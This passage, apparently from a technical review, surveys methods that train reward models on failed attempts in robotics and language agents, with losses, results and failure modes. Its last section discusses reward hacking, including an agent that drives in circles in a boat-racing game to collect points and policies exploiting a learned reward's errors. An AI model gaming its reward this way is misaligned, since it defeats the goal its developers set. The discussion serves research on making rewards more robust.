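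HERO uses an existing reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, without training it further, so the 2,000 problems don't include the data used to train that model. A version with 72 billion parameters gave about the same results.

*Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to language agents. Its reward model reasons about an agent's attempt before scoring it, and one version of the training method adds this score to rule-based rewards.

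### Poor attempts as a head start in robot control

In simulated robotics, even random behaviour can reduce the number of human comparisons needed. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Sub-optimal Data Pre-training (SDP), which trains the reward model before anyone gives feedback. A robot takes 50,000 random actions, and SDP labels each one with the lowest possible reward, usually zero. The reward model then learns to predict these labels by minimising

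(label − predicted reward)².

The robot next practises briefly with this reward model, so that the short clips people compare show new behaviour instead of more random movements. The reward model then trains on people's choices with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to four existing preference-learning methods on nine tasks. A program with access to the true reward made the comparisons. SDP significantly improved either the final result or the speed of learning in 23 of the 36 experiments and never made either significantly worse. The table shows the final scores for one of the methods, PEBBLE, averaged over five runs.

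| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with SDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up and balance a pole | 48 | 226 | 534 |
| Two-legged walking | 100 | 174 | 490 |
| Two-legged running | 200 | 583 | 705 |
| Four-legged walking | 500 | 350 | 753 |

PEBBLE had access to the same random data in both columns, so the gain came from how SDP used it. SDP also outperformed PEBBLE in a study where 16 people made the comparisons, 40 or 48 per run.

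These results probably don't carry over directly to language models. A robot moving at random does almost nothing right, so labelling every action zero is nearly correct. Labelling every step zero would be far less accurate for a capable language model's failed solutions, which often contain many sound steps.

### Rewards that depend on timing

*TW-CRL* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Time-Weighted Contrastive Reward Learning, which gives more weight to the later parts of an attempt. The method is designed for tasks with "trap states", from which an agent can't recover. For example, a robot that knocks an object off a table can no longer push it to the target. The environment doesn't penalise the mistake, so the agent may repeat it many times.

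TW-CRL labels each state in a successful attempt with +w(t) and each state in a failed one with −w(t), where t is the time step. The weight is

w(t) = 1 − (1 − f(t))^t, with f(t) = (e^(ct) − 1) / (e^(cT) − 1).

T is the length of the attempt and c controls how quickly the weight rises. With T at 100 and c at 0.1, the weight is 0.01 at step 25, 0.29 at step 50 and almost 1 at step 75. The reward model learns to predict the labels by minimising squared error. If a state appears equally often in successes and failures at the same point in time, its labels cancel and its reward is close to zero.

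Training starts with successful demonstrations only. The agent then practises with the learned reward, and its new successes and failures go into the reward model's data for the next round. Across eight control tasks, including mazes and robot arms, TW-CRL matched or beat six other methods. In a maze with traps, it scored 253, compared with 196 for the best alternative. On a robot-arm reaching task, it tied with an older method that learns only from successes.

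Using both successes and failures gave faster learning and slightly better final results than using either alone. Replacing the time weights with a flat +1 or −1 slowed learning. But the weights are based on timing and don't identify the mistake that caused a failure. If an agent makes a fatal wrong turn at step 10 and wanders until step 100, nearly all the penalty falls on the wandering.

### Large collections of failed robot runs

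Two robotics projects from 2026 train hybrid reward models on failed runs at a much larger scale. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, used more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot. Their model watches a video and reads the instruction, and its loss adds three parts:

progress loss + success loss + preference loss.

In Robometer's training data, the progress label for an expert run rises evenly from 0 to 1. A failed run has no progress labels, because its progress may rise and fall, so the model instead learns that a successful run with the same instruction is better. The data also include successful videos with a section played backwards, which show progress being undone. The method still pairs failures with successes, but it can create some of the failures from successful videos and needs no human comparisons. In tests of robot learning, policies trained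 using Robometer succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those trained with the best alternative.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFailAtlas*, collected 124,354 simulated runs, of which 85,969 failed. Their reward model predicts the robot's progress, whether it will succeed and what kind of mistake it has made. The loss adds the squared error in progress to success-or-failure losses for the other labels. During reinforcement learning, the robot's reward is

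change in progress + predicted success at the end − penalties for mistakes.

Across five tasks, policies trained with this reward succeeded 50.6% of the time, compared with 40.8% for policies trained with the simulator's success signal and about 40% for those trained with a learned reward without the failure labels. The failure labels didn't make the reward model better at predicting success or progress, so the gain probably came from the penalties, which show the policy what to avoid before the run ends.

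Both projects address a shortage of useful failure data in robotics. They are the closest examples of a hybrid reward model built from failed trajectories, but their experiments don't show that such a model would need less data than DPO on language tasks.

### Mistakes made by the reward model

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) present Failure-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning (FA-IRL), where "failures" are preference pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, rather than failed attempts. Because the failure is the reward model's, both answers in a pair may be perfectly good.

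Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward from behaviour. Patel and colleagues trained language models of 135 to 410 million parameters to write less toxic text. They then paired each trained model's output with the original model's output for the same prompt, and tried to recover the reward from 20,000 such pairs. One version of their loss is

max(0, required margin − actual margin),

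where the actual margin is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's. For most pairs, the required margin is 0.8. FA-IRL adds a second part to the score, which trains only on the failures and has to reach a larger margin. This second loss starts with ten times the normal weight, which shrinks over time. DPO also gives such pairs more weight, but FA-IRL increases the emphasis.

When Patel and colleagues retrained a model with the recovered reward, about 6% of its outputs were toxic, compared with about 9% using a reward from the standard method and 4% using the true reward. The evidence that FA-IRL recovers the true reward more faithfully is mixed. They write that the version that finds failures without extra labels has the lowest error, but in their results it is further from the true reward than the standard method (0.822 against 0.709). Only the versions that used toxicity labels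 to find failures came closer than their standard counterparts. FA-IRL also needs a complete pair for every example, so it doesn't help with unpaired failures.

### When the label is wrong

A reward model trained on failures will learn to penalise good attempts if a checker has marked them as failures. In the test by Tao and colleagues, about half of the 750 answers were correct. The best checker rejected almost a third of the correct ones, so about a quarter of the answers it marked as failures were correct. For a widely used but weaker checker, the share was about 40%. These problems were chosen for their awkward answer formats, so the usual error rate should be lower. Still, after training on hard-to-check problems with only a checker, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 47.4% on the easy tests, slightly below its score before training.

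SDP has the same weakness. It failed when Muslimani and Taylor gave it data from a fully trained robot, labelled with zeros. It can tolerate smaller errors if the training method keeps replacing the old labels with the reward model's latest scores. Performance fell when Muslimani and Taylor froze the labels at zero. RoboFailAtlas instead leaves uncertain labels out of the loss. Its machine-generated labels agreed with human reviewers 82.2% of the time, while people agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

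Emphasising difficult examples can worsen the effects of mislabelling. FA-IRL treats a mislabelled pair as a mistake by the reward model and gives it extra weight. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their method may confuse ambiguity with error.

An attempt can also fail at one goal while achieving another. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite the instruction to match what the agent did. If an agent searches correctly but for the wrong product, its run becomes a good example for a request about that product. The method improved results on web and tool-use tasks by 7.6% to 11.4% over fine-tuning on successes alone. It produces training examples for the policy, including DPO pairs, so it can use some failures without a reward model.

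### When the environment is to blame

An agent may do everything right and still fail because a website is down. If such faults occur at random, they add noise but needn't change which approach ranks higher. Suppose one run in ten fails for this reason. An approach that would otherwise succeed 80% of the time now succeeds 72% of the time, and one that would succeed 50% of the time now succeeds 45%. The gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 27, so the reward model needs more data to learn which approach is better.

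Faults that depend on the agent's behaviour are more harmful. If a website blocks users who make many searches, a reward model may learn to penalise careful research. That penalty is useful if the agent will always face the limit, but misleading if the limit exists only in the training environment. Li and colleagues' trap states raise a similar problem, since some come from the environment and others trap only weak policies. TW-CRL treats the last state of every failed run as a likely trap and doesn't distinguish between the two kinds.

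A reward model that reads the whole trajectory could, in principle, use an error message to avoid penalising the agent for a failure it didn't cause, but current models may not do this reliably. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well judges compare agents' attempts, including cases where the necessary tool was unavailable. All three types of judge had substantial difficulty, and their performance fell sharply on long attempts.

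### When the policy improves

A reward model trained on a weak policy's failures may be unreliable at scoring a stronger policy's mistakes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this problem distribution shift. In a robotics example from *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025), a reward model trained on 5,000 runs from a single saved policy with a success rate of about 45% missed many successes when it scored new runs.

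Reward models can also transfer poorly between datasets. On the RoboFailAtlas test runs, Robometer scored 0.75 at separating successes from failures, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another earlier model scored 0.52. Zhao and colleagues' model scored 0.99, but its training runs came from the same tasks and the same robot policy as the test runs, so that score is weak evidence of how it would perform on runs from a stronger policy.

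Collecting new failures as the policy improves should reduce the problem. V-STaR did better when it gathered 16 solutions per problem in each of three rounds than when it gathered all 48 at the start. Better generators made subtler mistakes, which gave the verifier harder examples to learn from. A reward model therefore can't be trained indefinitely on one stock of old failures.

Some signs of failure seem to carry over to new tasks and agents. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, trained a model called Precog-RM on successful and failed runs by language agents. Given a few examples from a new task, it could predict the outcome of other runs, and it also worked for agents it hadn't seen in training. Using it to stop some runs early during GRPO cut training computation by up to 47.3% with similar results. Predicting which runs will fail is easier than providing the reward,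 though, because the policy isn't learning to raise Precog-RM's scores.

### When the policy exploits the score

Any reward can have loopholes, even one written by people. Muslimani and Taylor cite a boat-racing game in which an agent earned the most points by driving in circles instead of finishing the race. A learned reward also makes errors that a policy can exploit. At the low threshold, the reward model tested by Tao and colleagues accepted 46% of wrong answers.

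V-STaR uses its verifier only to choose between finished answers, not to train the policy. This reduces the harm from the verifier's errors but doesn't eliminate it, because a larger set of candidates is more likely to contain a wrong answer that scores highly. V-STaR's lead over majority voting began to shrink with more than 64 candidates.

HERO limits the score's influence during training. With both ranges set to 0.05, the reward model can't make an answer the checker rejected score higher than one it accepted. Tao and colleagues found that blending the two signals without these limits made training unstable.

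The limits protect the policy least when every attempt has failed. GRPO's usual scaling would give the four wrong answers, with rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, advantages of about −1.26 to +1.26. The policy would then move towards the wrong answer that the reward model scored highest, with no correct answer in the group to counteract this.
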